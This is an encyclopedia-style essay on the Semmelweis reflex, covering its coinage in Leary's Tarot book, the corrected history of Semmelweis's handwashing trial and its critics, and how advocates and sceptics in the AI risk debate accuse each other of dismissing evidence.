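# The Semmelweis reflex and the dispute over dismissed AI risk warnings

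## What the term means and who coined it

The Semmelweis reflex, which some writers call the Semmelweis effect, means rejecting new evidence without weighing it because it contradicts established belief or practice. The name comes from Ignaz Semmelweis (1818–1865), a Hungarian physician who worked in a Vienna maternity clinic in the 1840s. In the usual telling, his colleagues refused to believe that washing their hands would save their patients. The term has since spread well beyond medicine. Some people who warn that advanced artificial intelligence could cause catastrophic harm apply it to those who dismiss the warning. Some AI enthusiasts also use it to describe people who doubt what AI systems can do.

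The Semmelweis reflex takes its name from the popular version of Ignaz Semmelweis's story, much of which historians have corrected, including the account of how his colleagues received him. In that version, the Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics, one staffed by doctors and medical students and the other by midwives. Childbed fever, an infection after childbirth, killed far more women in the doctors' clinic. The death rate there was about one in ten according to h2g2's *Ignaz Semmelweis and the Campaign for Healthy Hand-Washing*, and one in five according to Boing Boing's *The doctor who proved handwashing saves lives was locked in an asylum*. Women knew this, and according to The New York Review of Books, those admitted to the doctors' clinic begged to be transferred to the midwives' clinic. Unlike the midwives, the doctors performed autopsies. After his friend Jakob Kolletschka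 was cut by a scalpel in the autopsy room and died of what looked like the same disease, Semmelweis concluded that doctors' hands were carrying matter from the corpses to the mothers. He made the staff wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and the deaths fell. Senior physicians took offence, rejected the evidence and drove him out of Vienna. He began calling his opponents murderers, and in 1865 he died in an asylum of an infected wound, years before germ theory vindicated him.

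### A joke in a book about the Tarot

The definition that later writers quote comes from *The Game of Life* (Leary, 1979), by Timothy Leary, the American psychologist best known for promoting LSD. In it, Leary argued that the Tarot cards are a coded summary of human evolution, with twelve stages in the past and twelve still to come, most of the latter away from Earth. Peace Press published the book in California. It is part manifesto and part comic, with mock headlines, cartoons and advertisements.

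On page 43, under a tabloid headline about a Semmelweis scandal, Leary complains that the Tarot has repeatedly provoked the "Semmelweis Reflex". A footnote explains the phrase with an entry from the 23rd edition of an invented "Webster's Galactic Dictionary", written for readers on more advanced worlds. The entry defines the reflex as "Mob behavior found among primates and larval hominids on undeveloped planets", in which the mob punishes an important scientific discovery that it should reward. ("Larval" is the book's word for people who have not yet evolved beyond life on Earth.) The entry then summarizes Semmelweis's ruin and advises visitors from space to take a semester of mammalian psychology before landing.

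The phrase was thus first used to defend the Tarot, so page 43 is an early case of what critics call the Semmelweis gambit, the argument that an idea deserves belief because experts reject it. The entry's closing cross-references are just as loose. They include Andrei Sakharov, the Soviet physicist whose government punished him for his politics, not his physics, and Wilhelm Reich, the psychoanalyst who believed he had discovered a life energy called orgone, which other scientists never found. A better example appears elsewhere in the book. The English chemist John Newlands noticed a repeating pattern of eight among the chemical elements a few years before Dmitri Mendeleev published the periodic table, and his colleagues laughed at him. Leary suggests this may have been the Semmelweis reflex too.

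The entry's author is uncertain. The 1979 edition credits Leary as the writer and, on a separate line, credits Robert Anton Wilson, the novelist and co-author of the *Illuminatus!* trilogy, for "Historical and Scholarly Scripts". A short biography of a nineteenth-century doctor could well count as a historical script, which would suggest that Wilson wrote it. But entries from the same mock dictionary appear throughout the book, including one on Leary's own theory, and the Semmelweis entry is unsigned. A bookseller lists the later New Falcon edition, *The Game of Life* (1993), as Leary's work with contributions by Wilson, which does not settle the question.

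Later writers have simply picked a name. Whonamedit's *The Semmelweis' reflex*, an entry in an online dictionary of medical eponyms, attributes the definition to Leary alone. Boing Boing credits Wilson with the coinage, and h2g2 credits both men. A page at Ohio State University (2016) calls the book Wilson's and the definition Leary's. The wording has also changed, since in Whonamedit's version somebody beats Semmelweis to death in the madhouse, whereas in the 1979 text he only dies there. Unless a draft or a letter turns up, it is safest to credit the book without choosing between the two men.

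### From punishing a discoverer to rejecting evidence

Under the 1979 definition, the reflex occurs when a crowd makes someone suffer for discovering a fact. Some scholars still use the term in a similar way. Schreiner, a classical philologist at the University of Vienna, presents Semmelweis as a victim of both harassment and the Semmelweis reflex.

Most current definitions leave out the mob and the suffering. h2g2 prints the old definition next to one from a 2019 paper by Gupta and colleagues in the journal *World Neurosurgery*, which defines the reflex as a tendency to stick to existing beliefs and reject new ideas that contradict them, despite adequate evidence. ExP Platform's *The Semmelweis Reflex*, a page on a site about controlled experiments in software, defines it similarly, and its subtitle refers to rejecting results that contradict strongly held beliefs. By this standard, a manager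 who dismisses an unwelcome test result shows the reflex, even if nobody loses a job as a result.

The newer definitions also replace the old one's "fact" with "evidence", "knowledge" or "ideas". A fact is true by definition, but good evidence can still support a false conclusion, as when a promising drug fails in a larger trial. People who use the term can therefore disagree, without noticing, about whether the rejected claim must be true. This matters a great deal when they use it in a dispute that is still unsettled.

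### The outcome sense and the process sense

In the outcome sense of the term, people show the Semmelweis reflex only if the claim they rejected was true. In the process sense, they show it if they rejected a claim without examining it, whether or not it was true, because it contradicted what they already believed or did.

Suppose an engineer sends a water company a report arguing that its new pipes are leaching a toxin into the supply. The company's chief chemist, who has used such pipes for thirty years, throws the report away unread. Later tests show that the pipes leach nothing. The chemist has shown the reflex in the process sense but not in the outcome sense, because the rejected claim was false.

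Now suppose a different engineer warns the same chemist that a dangerous bacterium is growing in the reservoir. This time the chemist reads the report, takes samples at a dozen points, pays an outside laboratory to repeat the analysis, finds nothing and rejects the warning. Two years later a more sensitive test detects the bacterium, which had been there all along. This is not a case of the Semmelweis reflex in the process sense, because the chemist examined the claim as well as the available tools allowed before wrongly rejecting it. People who judge by outcomes alone may still call it one because the engineer was right.

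Only the process sense is useful while a dispute is still open. Applying the outcome sense requires knowing that the rejected claim is true, which is what the two sides disagree about, so anyone who accuses the critics of the reflex in that sense has assumed the conclusion. The process sense concerns the critics' conduct, which outsiders can check today. They can ask whether the critics have read the argument, can restate it in terms its author would accept, and have said what observation would change their minds. The answers show how well the critics did their job, but leave open whether the claim is true.

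The process sense has its own difficulty, because it depends on why someone dismissed the evidence. The chemist who throws out the report may be protecting a belief, or may just have too many other reports to read. Motives are hard to see from outside, and a critic's silence is weak evidence of any particular motive.

### Biases that resemble it, and ordinary doubt

The reflex overlaps with several habits that psychologists have studied, including confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. This bias affects both how people search for evidence and how they interpret it, so someone can read an opponent's entire report and still show the bias by dwelling on the weak paragraphs. The reflex in the process sense is cruder, because the person dismisses the report without reading it.

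Belief perseverance is keeping a belief when the grounds for it no longer hold. It concerns how people treat an old belief rather than how they receive a new one, so it can occur when nobody has proposed an alternative. Groupthink occurs when members of a group value agreement so highly that they stop considering other options. A doctor working alone can reject a paper unread, but only a group, such as a medical faculty, can suffer from groupthink.

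Reasonable scepticism is the hardest of these to tell apart from the reflex. A patent examiner who receives the year's fifth design for a perpetual motion machine will probably not work through the drawings. As with the reflex, the examiner is dismissing something that contradicts established belief without fully reading it. But the belief here is the conservation of energy, and the examiner is relying on the enormous body of experiment that supports it. The dismissal remains reasonable because the examiner could say what would reopen the question, such as a working machine, and would look if someone produced one. A sceptic who cannot say what would reopen the question is in a weaker position. There is no sharp line between reasonable scepticism and the reflex, and people on opposite sides of a dispute will usually draw it in different places.

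### The nearest evidence

The Ohio State University page describes "Semmelweis reflex" as a metaphor. The term does not name a physiological reflex or a measured psychological effect, and there is no standard test for the behaviour or estimate of how common it is. The closest research measured something slightly different.

In 2010 the psychologist Geoffrey Munro published two experiments on what he called the scientific impotence excuse, in which people who meet unwelcome findings decide that science cannot answer the question. He chose the question of whether homosexuality is linked to mental illness because science could plainly study it, and because it lacked the ready-made attacks on scientists that come with evolution or climate change. According to a review on the CUNY Academic Commons, Munro divided participants by their existing beliefs about the link and gave them summaries of five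 studies, altered so that all five supported the same conclusion. Half of each group read summaries that supported their view, and half read summaries that challenged it.

Whichever side they started from, participants whose view the studies challenged agreed more strongly that scientific methods could not settle the matter. The British Psychological Society adds that they also agreed more strongly than a control group, and that they rated science as less able to answer other questions, about spanking, herbal supplements, and astrology and personality. In the second experiment, Munro asked participants to choose a source of information on an unrelated topic from five options, including scientific research, and those whose beliefs the studies had supported were the ones who favoured science. Nobody in either experiment gave up their original belief.

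Munro explained the pattern by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two conflicting thoughts. When scientific findings contradict a person's belief, deciding that science cannot study the question relieves the discomfort. It also lets the person dismiss five studies at once without finding a fault in any of them, which is quite close to the process sense of the reflex.

There are reasons to be cautious about Munro's finding. The CUNY reviewer calculated a statistical power of about 0.69 for the main analyses, below the customary 0.80, so experiments of this size would miss a real effect as large as the one Munro reported about three times in ten. That figure comes from Munro's own results and adds little to them, so replication is a better check. Rosman, Kerwer and colleagues, in *Person- and Situation-Specific Factors in Discounting Science via Scientific Impotence Excuses*, set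 out to repeat the finding and to examine contradictory evidence as another possible cause. Someone with no cherished belief to defend may still conclude that science cannot answer a question after reading four studies on each side. Munro's work also differs from the Vienna story because his participants had read the summaries, as the experiment required, and were not experts defending the practice of their own profession.

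The best evidence about experts comes from economics. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested the quip that new ideas win when their opponents die. They counted who published in the fields of 452 eminent life scientists before and after the scientists died prematurely. A premature death is mostly unconnected with the state of the field, so a change that follows it is more likely to be an effect of the scientist's absence.

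After the star scientists died, their collaborators published far fewer articles, while other researchers published 8.6% more on average, according to the working paper by Azoulay and colleagues. The additional papers were unusually likely to be highly cited and to come from people new to the field. The economists concluded that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long" and that outsiders face intellectual and social barriers as well as a shortage of resources.

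This is real evidence that an established figure can keep newcomers out, and the citations suggest that some of the excluded work was good. It is weaker evidence of a reflex. If an outsider never submits a paper because the star's former students sit on the grant panel, the outsider has been obstructed, but nobody has rejected their evidence unread. The rise of 8.6% is also much smaller than we would expect if, as in the popular picture, a profession shut out the truth until its leaders were dead.

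## What historians have corrected in the Semmelweis story

From 1784 to 1822, about one mother in a hundred died at the Vienna maternity hospital. The director, Lucas Boër, refused to use corpses for teaching, so students practised on a model. In 1823 Johann Klein replaced him and routine autopsies began. The death rate passed 7% that year, according to Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*. The hospital later split into two clinics, and their death rates stayed fairly close while doctors and midwives trained in both. In October 1840 a government decree sent the medical students to the first clinic and the trainee midwives to the second. From 1841 to 1846, 9.9% of mothers died in the first clinic and 3.9% in the second, according to figures that Stang, Standl and Poole (2022) recalculated from Semmelweis's tables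 in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*.

Admissions switched from one clinic to the other every 24 hours, except that the first clinic took everyone from Friday afternoon to Sunday afternoon. Women were not supposed to choose their clinic, so the day a woman arrived decided where she went, which is close to random assignment. Stang and colleagues point out that women dreaded the first clinic and tried to arrive on the other days, and that healthier women were probably better at managing it, which would have left the first clinic with frailer patients. Noakes, Borresen and colleagues (2007), in *Semmelweis and the aetiology of puerperal sepsis 160 years on*, doubt that many women could put off labour for a day or two. Another flaw may have made the gap in death rates look smaller than it was. When deaths mounted, the first clinic moved its sick patients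 to other wards, where their deaths no longer counted against it.

Kolletschka, the friend cut in the autopsy room, died on 13 March 1847, while Semmelweis was between two terms as the first clinic's assistant physician. Doctors thought of childbed fever as a disease of women who had just given birth, so finding the same damage in a man persuaded Semmelweis that both illnesses were blood poisoning. He returned to his post a week after Kolletschka's death and got permission to try chlorine washing. Washing began in the second half of May, so June was the first full month.

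### A messier trial than the legend

The death rate in the first clinic did not simply fall when washing began. The table combines the monthly counts from Stang and colleagues with the totals from Lynøe and colleagues.

| Period | Conditions in the first clinic | Mothers who died |
|---|---|---|
| 1841–1846 | Doctors and students go from autopsies to the wards | 9.9% |
| January–March 1847 | Few autopsies, no chlorine washing | 2.9% |
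| April–May 1847 | Semmelweis returns and resumes autopsies; washing starts in late May | 15.3% |
| June–December 1847 | Chlorine washing on entering the ward | 3.04% |
| 1848 | Chlorine washing between patients as well | 1.27% |
| 1854 | Washing nominally still required | 9.1% |

From January to March 1847 nobody was washing in chlorine, yet the death rate was slightly lower than in the seven months after washing began. Semmelweis's explanation was that his stand-in, Franz Breit, seldom visited the morgue and the students followed Breit's example, so they carried little to the patients on their hands. When Semmelweis came back and resumed his autopsies, deaths rose sharply. His explanation is probably right, and it meant that he had been infecting patients himself, as he later acknowledged. But a colleague looking at the numbers in late 1847 would have seen that the rate could fall to 3%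 and jump to 15% when nobody was washing in chlorine.

The size of the effect depended on which months counted as "before" handwashing. Ferdinand von Hebra, a Viennese physician, announced the discovery in a journal editorial in December 1847 and gave a death rate of 18% before washing and 2.45% after it. Kadar and Croft (2020) explain in *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected* that the 18% came from April and May alone and left out the previous three months, when deaths were low.

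A misprint in Semmelweis's 1861 book had the opposite effect, making the fall in the death rate look smaller. The book lists 912 births and six deaths for February 1847, but the neighbouring months had about 300 births each, and the death rate printed beside the entry, just under 2%, fits 312 births. Using 312 instead of 912 raises the death rate for January to May from 5.6% (120 deaths in 2,134 births) to 7.8% (120 in 1,534). The later fall to 3.04% is then about three-fifths, rather than less than half.

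Lynøe and colleagues think the lower figure strengthened Klein's belief that the change was natural variation. This is doubtful because the error appears in the 1861 book, published more than a decade after the trial, and Hebra's editorial used neither 5.6% nor 7.8%. The supplement to the paper by Stang and colleagues also notes that another table in the book has the correct February figure.

Deaths rose again in the autumn of 1847. Semmelweis blamed careless washing in September. In October the doctors began their rounds with a woman who had a suppurating cancer of the womb, and they washed their hands only with soap before moving on. Eleven of the next twelve women developed childbed fever. Semmelweis concluded that living patients could also be a source of the disease, and made everyone disinfect their hands between examinations. In 1848 the first clinic's death rate fell to 1.27%, compared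 with 1.33% in the second.

Maternal mortality also fell in the midwives' clinic, where the chlorine rule did not apply, from 3.9% to 1.3%. Something other than washing could therefore have caused about two and a half percentage points of the first clinic's fall, which leaves a still very large effect of about six points for the washing. In the James Lind Library's *How dramatic were the effects of handwashing on maternal mortality*, Pierre La Rochelle and Anne-Sophie Julien tested the first clinic's monthly figures using methods that didn't exist in 1848. Their model accounted for seasons and for correlation between successive months, and they still found the effect.

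The 9.1% of 1854 is harder to interpret. Semmelweis suspected that his successors, Carl Braun and then Carl's brother Gustav, had let the students neglect the washing. Both opposed his theory. He may have been right, but to doubters a bad year under the washing rule looked like another epidemic. In *Ignaz Phillip Semmelweis studies of death in childbirth* (James Lind Library, 2013), the medical historian Irvine Loudon gives an average of 3.6% for the first clinic from 1848 to 1859. That is far below the old level, so the staff had probably not given up washing altogether.

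### Allies, imitators and predecessors

Hebra, the physician Josef Skoda and the pathologist Carl von Rokitansky, all leading figures in Viennese medicine, supported Semmelweis. In a second editorial, in April 1848, Hebra compared the discovery to Edward Jenner's smallpox vaccine. Skoda lectured on it to the Academy of Sciences in October 1849. Semmelweis spoke to the Vienna Society of Physicians on 15 May 1850, and the society discussed the subject again in June and July. Abroad, Gustav Michaelis, who directed the maternity hospital in Kiel, also supported him. An American journal notice of January 1852, *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*, described his evidence as "overwhelming testimony".

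Some doctors adopted Semmelweis's handwashing but rejected his theory, and Lynøe and colleagues think many did. Loudon finds that Semmelweis had few supporters and very little effect on obstetric practice. In his account, antisepsis reached maternity wards only in the 1880s, through the surgeon Joseph Lister, who had not heard of Semmelweis when he developed his methods. Both views could be true if clinics adopted handwashing unevenly and did not keep it up.

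In Britain, the response was instead that the idea was not new. Alexander Gordon had argued in Aberdeen in 1795 that birth attendants carried childbed fever from patient to patient, and Oliver Wendell Holmes made the same case in Boston in 1843. *Medico-Chirurgical Society of Edinburgh* (1846) reports that at a meeting in November 1845, a Dr Peddie read a series of cases to show that the disease was contagious. James Young Simpson, the Edinburgh obstetrician, wrote Semmelweis a stinging letter saying that British doctors had known this for years. Simpson missed what was new in Semmelweis's work. Semmelweis held that the poison could come from a corpse or an infected knee as well as from another case of childbed fever, and he had a trial to support him.

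The earlier dispute also bears on the often-repeated remark that doctors are gentlemen and a gentleman's hands are clean. Writers attribute it to Charles Meigs, a professor of midwifery in Philadelphia, but it is doubtful that he was replying to Semmelweis, as they often suggest. Meigs was already arguing about the fever in Philadelphia in January 1843, four years before the Vienna trial, when he sent a journal a letter (*Letter from Dr. Meigs*) about a colleague there, Dr Rutter, who had seen some seventy cases in his own practice, far more than any other practitioner in the city. A 2025 article, *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818–1865)*, still lists Meigs among Semmelweis's opponents, but the statement it quotes attacks the idea of contagion in general and does not mention Vienna.

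### The reasons his critics gave

Carl Levy, who ran the maternity hospital in Copenhagen, objected that the trace of matter under a doctor's fingernails was too small to kill anyone, and that the fall in deaths was a statistical fluctuation. The first objection was reasonable for a poison, since a poison's effect depends on the dose. Robert Koch, one of the founders of germ theory, later argued that if so little material can kill, it must contain something alive that multiplies in the body. Levy had noticed a real gap in the theory, which the discovery that bacteria cause the disease later filled.

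Klein shared the second objection, and Kadar and Croft argue that it was the main one. They also show that the stronger results of 1848 were in print by April 1849. Lynøe and colleagues believe that these results stayed out of print until 1861, and that Hebra did his friend a disservice by publishing too early. Friedrich Wieger, a Strasbourg obstetrician who had visited the clinic when washing began, published the first clinic's figures for 1840 to 1848 in a French journal. The clinic had 45 deaths in 1848, compared with between 238 and 521 in earlier years. An editorial in the *Gazette médicale de Paris* discussed the figures in 1850. Its writer allowed that the doctrine might be true, but replied that epidemics of childbed fever come and go, so a fall in deaths after washing began did not prove that washing had caused it.

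This was a fair point about a before-and-after comparison, though the midwives' clinic next door partly answers it, because an epidemic caused by the air or the weather should have struck both clinics alike. Wieger also reported that the hospital had made the two clinics swap wards before Semmelweis's time, and that the deaths moved with the first clinic to its new rooms.

Semmelweis tried to answer the objection with animal experiments. In 1849 he put infected matter into nine rabbits that had just given birth, and seven of them showed damage like that in women who had died of childbed fever. The experiments stopped early, and a second series the next year, under the physiologist Ernst Brücke, gave ambiguous results. Wieger also tried but could not infect his rabbits.

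The theory was also hard to accept. To believe it, a doctor had to give up the two usual explanations, bad air and cosmic or atmospheric influences, and got no new account of disease in return. Semmelweis also insisted that decaying animal matter caused every case. Other doctors thought childbed fever had many causes, and Carl Braun's textbook listed thirty, with infection from corpses twenty-eighth. When a patient fell ill even though everyone had washed, Semmelweis could say that the matter had formed inside her body. He had little evidence for this, and it made the theory very difficult to refute. His single cause was also not quite right, since the agent was bacteria, which he never identified.

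### Late publication and angry letters

Semmelweis was free to publish, and his friends urged him to, but for years he left the publishing to them. He explained in the preface to his book that he disliked polemics and had trusted that the truth would prevail in time. Apart from the lecture of 1850, he said little in public until an essay in 1858. The book, dated 1861, runs to more than 500 pages, and Loudon finds some passages very clear and others muddled, repetitive and bellicose.

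Semmelweis relied on friends to publicize his findings. Schreiner writes that they spread the findings by word of mouth but failed to mention that living patients could be a source of infection, which gave critics an excuse to ignore him. Kadar and Croft think historians have made too much of this, because Hebra's first editorial and Wieger's article both mentioned sources other than corpses.

After hostile reviews of the book, Semmelweis published open letters to individual professors, including Friedrich Scanzoni in Würzburg, and finally one to all professors of obstetrics. He called his critics murderers in these letters. The letters cannot explain the original rejection, which came more than ten years earlier, though he may have been just as abrasive in person.

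### Illness and death

The belief that rejection drove Semmelweis mad is old and persistent. *Puerperal Infection*, an early medical address, says he fretted himself into insanity and died of a wound from an operation. Dash, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Dr. Ignaz Phillip Semmelweis*, still link his mental decline to the rejection of his work. The historian Barron Lerner, in *Searching for Semmelweis*, found a similar claim on display at the Budapest museum in Semmelweis's birthplace.

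His career in Hungary fits this poorly. He became a professor at Pest in 1855, turned down a chair in Zurich in 1857, married, had five children, and published five papers on other subjects between 1862 and 1865. His behaviour became alarming only in his last years. K. Codell Carter, his translator and biographer, thought the illness could not be diagnosed now, but named Alzheimer's disease, late syphilis and exhaustion as possibilities. Loudon suspects that the illness had already begun when Semmelweis was writing his book. If so, it may have caused some of the quarrelling, rather than being caused by it.

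In the summer of 1865 Hebra lured Semmelweis to a Vienna asylum on the pretext of showing him a new institute, and he died there two weeks later, on 13 August. Noakes and colleagues describe a large abscess in the chest wall that had broken through towards the heart. They trace it to wounds he received when attendants restrained him by force. Kadar (2019), in *Rediscovering Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818-1865)*, also concludes that he died of a beating, while Loudon regards the cause of death as unsettled. Either way, the evidence points to what happened in the asylum rather than to the reception of his theory sixteen years earlier.

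### Why historians still disagree

By the 1980s the heroic version had begun to give way to one that blamed Semmelweis. Loudon dismisses most twentieth-century claims for him as "sheer nonsense" and describes a dogmatic man who could not bear criticism. The surgeon Sherwin Nuland, in *The Doctors' Plague* (2003), also thought he could have achieved more by explaining himself better and making fewer enemies. The philosopher Dana Tulodziecki goes further in *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis* (2013). She argues that Semmelweis was not the excellent reasoner philosophers had taken him for, in which case it is not very puzzling that his colleagues were unconvinced.

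According to Kadar and Croft, she argues partly that Semmelweis had twice before announced the only cause of the disease and had to revise it. They reply that he never published these earlier versions. He thought corpses were the only source for a few months in 1847, and he had widened the theory by his first public lecture. That is enough to reject the charge that he kept changing his story in public, but a critic could still fault his reasoning. In his 2019 article, Kadar calls the emphasis on Semmelweis's character a recent myth. He points instead to a fight over academic freedom at the university, which turned Klein against Semmelweis. Carter also thought politics mattered, since Klein was a conservative and Semmelweis a Hungarian in the revolutionary year of 1848.

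Lynøe and colleagues were answering another philosopher, Zuzana Parusniková, who attributes the resistance mainly to Semmelweis's claim of a single cause and to poor communication. They accept that both played a part but give more weight to deference to eminent men and to what the results implied. If Semmelweis was right, midwives were safer than professors, and physicians had killed thousands of women. Michaelis accepted the theory and later killed himself, apparently out of guilt over the death of a young relative he had examined. Lynøe and colleagues have a stake in the argument, however, because they have long criticized the mainstream view of how to diagnose shaken babies and cite that dispute as a modern parallel.

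### How much of the reflex is left

Levy, Klein and the Paris editorial writer all gave reasons, and two of their arguments were good for the time, so the reception as a whole is a poor example of the Semmelweis reflex in the process sense. Klein's later protest over an inquiry into the results is a better example. In 1848 Skoda persuaded the medical faculty to set up a commission to examine the results and the records of women who had given birth in the street, who seldom caught the fever. The faculty left Klein off the commission, and he protested. The ministry then intervened, and the commission never began work. Semmelweis later asked for the street-birth records himself and could not get them.

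In March 1849 Klein let Semmelweis's appointment lapse, although most of the faculty wanted to extend it. When the rabbit experiments proved inconclusive the following year, Brücke advised Semmelweis to continue the clinical trial, but by then he had no clinic. Someone who honestly believed that the fall in deaths was chance had good reason to want more months of data, but Klein helped prevent Semmelweis from collecting them. The surviving documents do not show whether Klein was defending a belief, his reputation or his authority over the clinic.

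## How each side of the AI dispute uses the idea

People who argue about AI rarely mention Semmelweis, and the few who do are mostly writing on forums and blogs. Far more make a similar argument without naming him, saying that experts will not look at the evidence because they could not bear the conclusion. They usually cite tobacco, climate change, continental drift or quantum mechanics as historical support.

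People who invoke the Semmelweis reflex in the AI dispute accuse experts of denying different things. AI risk scepticism is the view that warnings of catastrophe from advanced AI are mistaken, exaggerated or unsupported. Capability scepticism is doubt that AI systems can do, or will soon do, what people claim they can. Someone can hold one view without the other. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that humans want to control others because evolution gave them that drive, and that engineers have no reason to build it into a machine. If he is right, even a very capable machine need not be dangerous. Conversely, someone who thinks chatbots are very unreliable may be alarmed that a hospital depends on one.

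### AI researchers accused of ignoring the danger

A 2025 comment on a forum where people have debated AI risk for years uses the term explicitly. The commenter was researching the Semmelweis reflex, "unbearable knowledge" and "defensive unknowing" to understand how people make decisions about threats to human survival, including AI. The last two phrases suggest that people reject some knowledge because it is too painful to accept. But the commenter didn't name any sceptics or any evidence they had refused to examine, so the other side had nothing to answer. Most of the comment politely asks how best to share the ideas.

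The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made the argument at length in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), without mentioning Semmelweis. The establishment in his version is AI researchers and the companies that employ them. He argues that people whose careers, funding and stock options depend on building AI will struggle to accept that it may be unsafe, and he compares them to the tobacco companies that assured the public cigarettes were harmless. In the popular account, the Vienna doctors had a similar motive, because accepting Semmelweis's claim would have meant admitting that their own hands were killing patients. Yampolskiy also offers kinder explanations. Some sceptics have never read the literature on AI risk, and others have met only weak versions of the arguments. Many are experts in the wrong subject, just as an expert on cement may know little about where to put emergency exits.

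As evidence of the danger, Yampolskiy cites the poor security of ordinary software, open letters with thousands of signatures, and the possibility that someone will build a malicious AI on purpose. He considers the last point almost undeniable. It is hard to dispute that someone could do this, but the sceptics ask how much damage such a system could do.

Yampolskiy's appeal to consensus is weaker. He defines AI risk denial as doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk, in language adapted from Wikipedia's article on climate change denial. That consensus is strongest among AI safety researchers, who tend to enter the field because they are already worried. When sceptics reply that most AI researchers are not worried, he disputes this and adds that a vote cannot settle facts. His historical examples conflict in the same way. Climate change deniers reject what most specialists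 have found, but most specialists were wrong about continental drift. By using both examples, he can cite majority opinion as evidence when it supports him and dismiss it as prejudice otherwise.

Yampolskiy quotes the sceptics' answers, and several are real arguments. Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, objects that doomsday scenarios depend on a long series of events, and that the catastrophe won't happen if any one of them doesn't. In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reviewed earlier writing on an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and remained sceptical. Yampolskiy presents the panel as an example of the attitude he criticizes. But its members looked at the arguments before rejecting them, so even if they were wrong, this was not the Semmelweis reflex in the process sense.

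Yampolskiy comes closer to showing the reflex himself when he discusses a 2016 talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski. He calls some of its arguments too weak to be worth describing and says that names such as "Emus" and "My Roommate" hint at their quality, though he refers readers to two replies by other people. He is more careful elsewhere, accepting that doubt about future superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is scepticism rather than denial, because nobody can yet test such a system. He also admits that he would benefit if his field grew, and proposes that juries of scientists from other fields judge the evidence.

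In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a longer survey with the same main title, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) separate denialists, who dismiss the dangers altogether, from sceptics, who accept some risk but question its extent. The distinction is useful, but they then sort the objections by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes that all the objections are mistaken. They are also inconsistent about motives. In their introduction they promise to reveal the critics' motivations implicitly, but they later write that they cannot in good faith say whether any sceptic has a hidden agenda.

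Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy discuss the sceptic Michael Littman, a computer scientist who said in a 2015 interview that proposing specific safety mechanisms for human-level AI was like trying to engineer airbags before anyone had thought of cars, though he had no objection to raising awareness. They reply that researchers have already published a great deal on AI safety, and that AI systems are already in use. The number of publications does not show that any of the research will help. The second reply is better, and it has grown stronger since 2015 because researchers can now test safety methods on much more capable systems.

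*Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) analyses the sceptics' arguments philosophically. This approach is more promising because an argument can be sound even if the person making it owns shares in an AI company.

Whether sceptics have looked at the case for AI risk is partly a factual question. The AI researcher David Krueger wrote in *Facing ai extinction* (2023) that, in his experience, other AI researchers often did not know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.) This evidence is the best support for the accusation, because it concerns what sceptics have read rather than what they feel. But it does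 not show that ignorance causes the lack of concern. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and people who find the premise implausible may stop reading early, as a patent examiner does with a perpetual motion machine.

### AI safety researchers accused in turn

AI safety researchers have faced the same complaint from someone more pessimistic than they are. In *When the Alarm Bell Is Silenced*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, funnyfranco (2025) argues that competition to build more capable AI makes human extinction inevitable, and that the people whose job is to study the danger will not admit it. The supposed establishment here is the AI safety community and the universities. According to funnyfranco, their members can call the problem difficult but not hopeless, because their grants and careers depend on hope and because despair would be hard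 to live with. The essay relies on reasoning rather than data, since nobody can collect data on a superintelligence that does not exist.

The essay includes some of the replies funnyfranco received. One, from a well-respected person funnyfranco does not name, began "Without reading the paper". That looks like the reflex in the process sense, although the person may just have been busy. Readers on another forum gave funnyfranco's main essay a score of minus 13 but left no comments, so their reasons are unknown.

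When someone pointed out that countries had cooperated to repair the ozone layer, funnyfranco gave a more substantive reply, that ozone depletion was a far simpler problem. The correspondent said that this did not prove cooperation on AI was impossible, and funnyfranco dismissed the remark as no counterargument. But anyone who claims that extinction is inevitable has to rule out every escape, so it is fair to point to one that remains open. In the essay itself, funnyfranco wavers on whether extinction is inevitable, writing that quick action could leave a slim chance of survival.

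The precedents funnyfranco chose were quantum mechanics, which many physicists disliked because it violated their intuitions, and neural networks, which most AI researchers neglected for decades. The philosopher David Thorstad replied that academics had developed quantum mechanics themselves and accepted it after rigorous testing. He wrote that they apply such standards because many theories in fundamental physics turn out to be false, and the false ones have to be identified. Another commenter added that Einstein had disputed the interpretation of quantum mechanics, not its findings, and that people rejected funnyfranco's arguments because the arguments were weak.

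Neural networks are the better precedent, because researchers did neglect an idea that turned out to work. funnyfranco gives private laboratories most of the credit for the revival, but the 2012 image-recognition result that did most to start it came from a group at the University of Toronto.

funnyfranco replied to Thorstad, claiming to respect academic rigour and to object only to how academics decide whom to take seriously. funnyfranco also thanked Thorstad for his "unintentional validation", saying that Thorstad had criticized the analogy and not the central claim. But Thorstad had given reasons for his vote, as funnyfranco had asked critics to do. If both silence and a reasoned objection confirm the theory, it is hard to see what response could count against it.

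Some critics of AI risk warnings have made the same kind of argument against the people who issue them, though none seems to have used Semmelweis's name. A forum contributor complained that much theorizing about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, is shielded from falsification, and that many of its central ideas make no testable predictions until AI has begun its rapid rise to superintelligence. Another participant agreed, and added that people in the field now forget or play down assumptions they held in 2019, sometimes deliberately, to make the field's record look better. Here the establishment is the older generation of alignment theorists, the neglected evidence is what has happened in AI since then, and the alleged motive is reputation.

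Krueger gives part of an answer in his article, arguing that no safe experiment could show definitively whether an AI system would kill everyone. That is a good reason not to demand a decisive test, but theorists can still say what they expect to see in weaker systems and revise their views if they do not see it.

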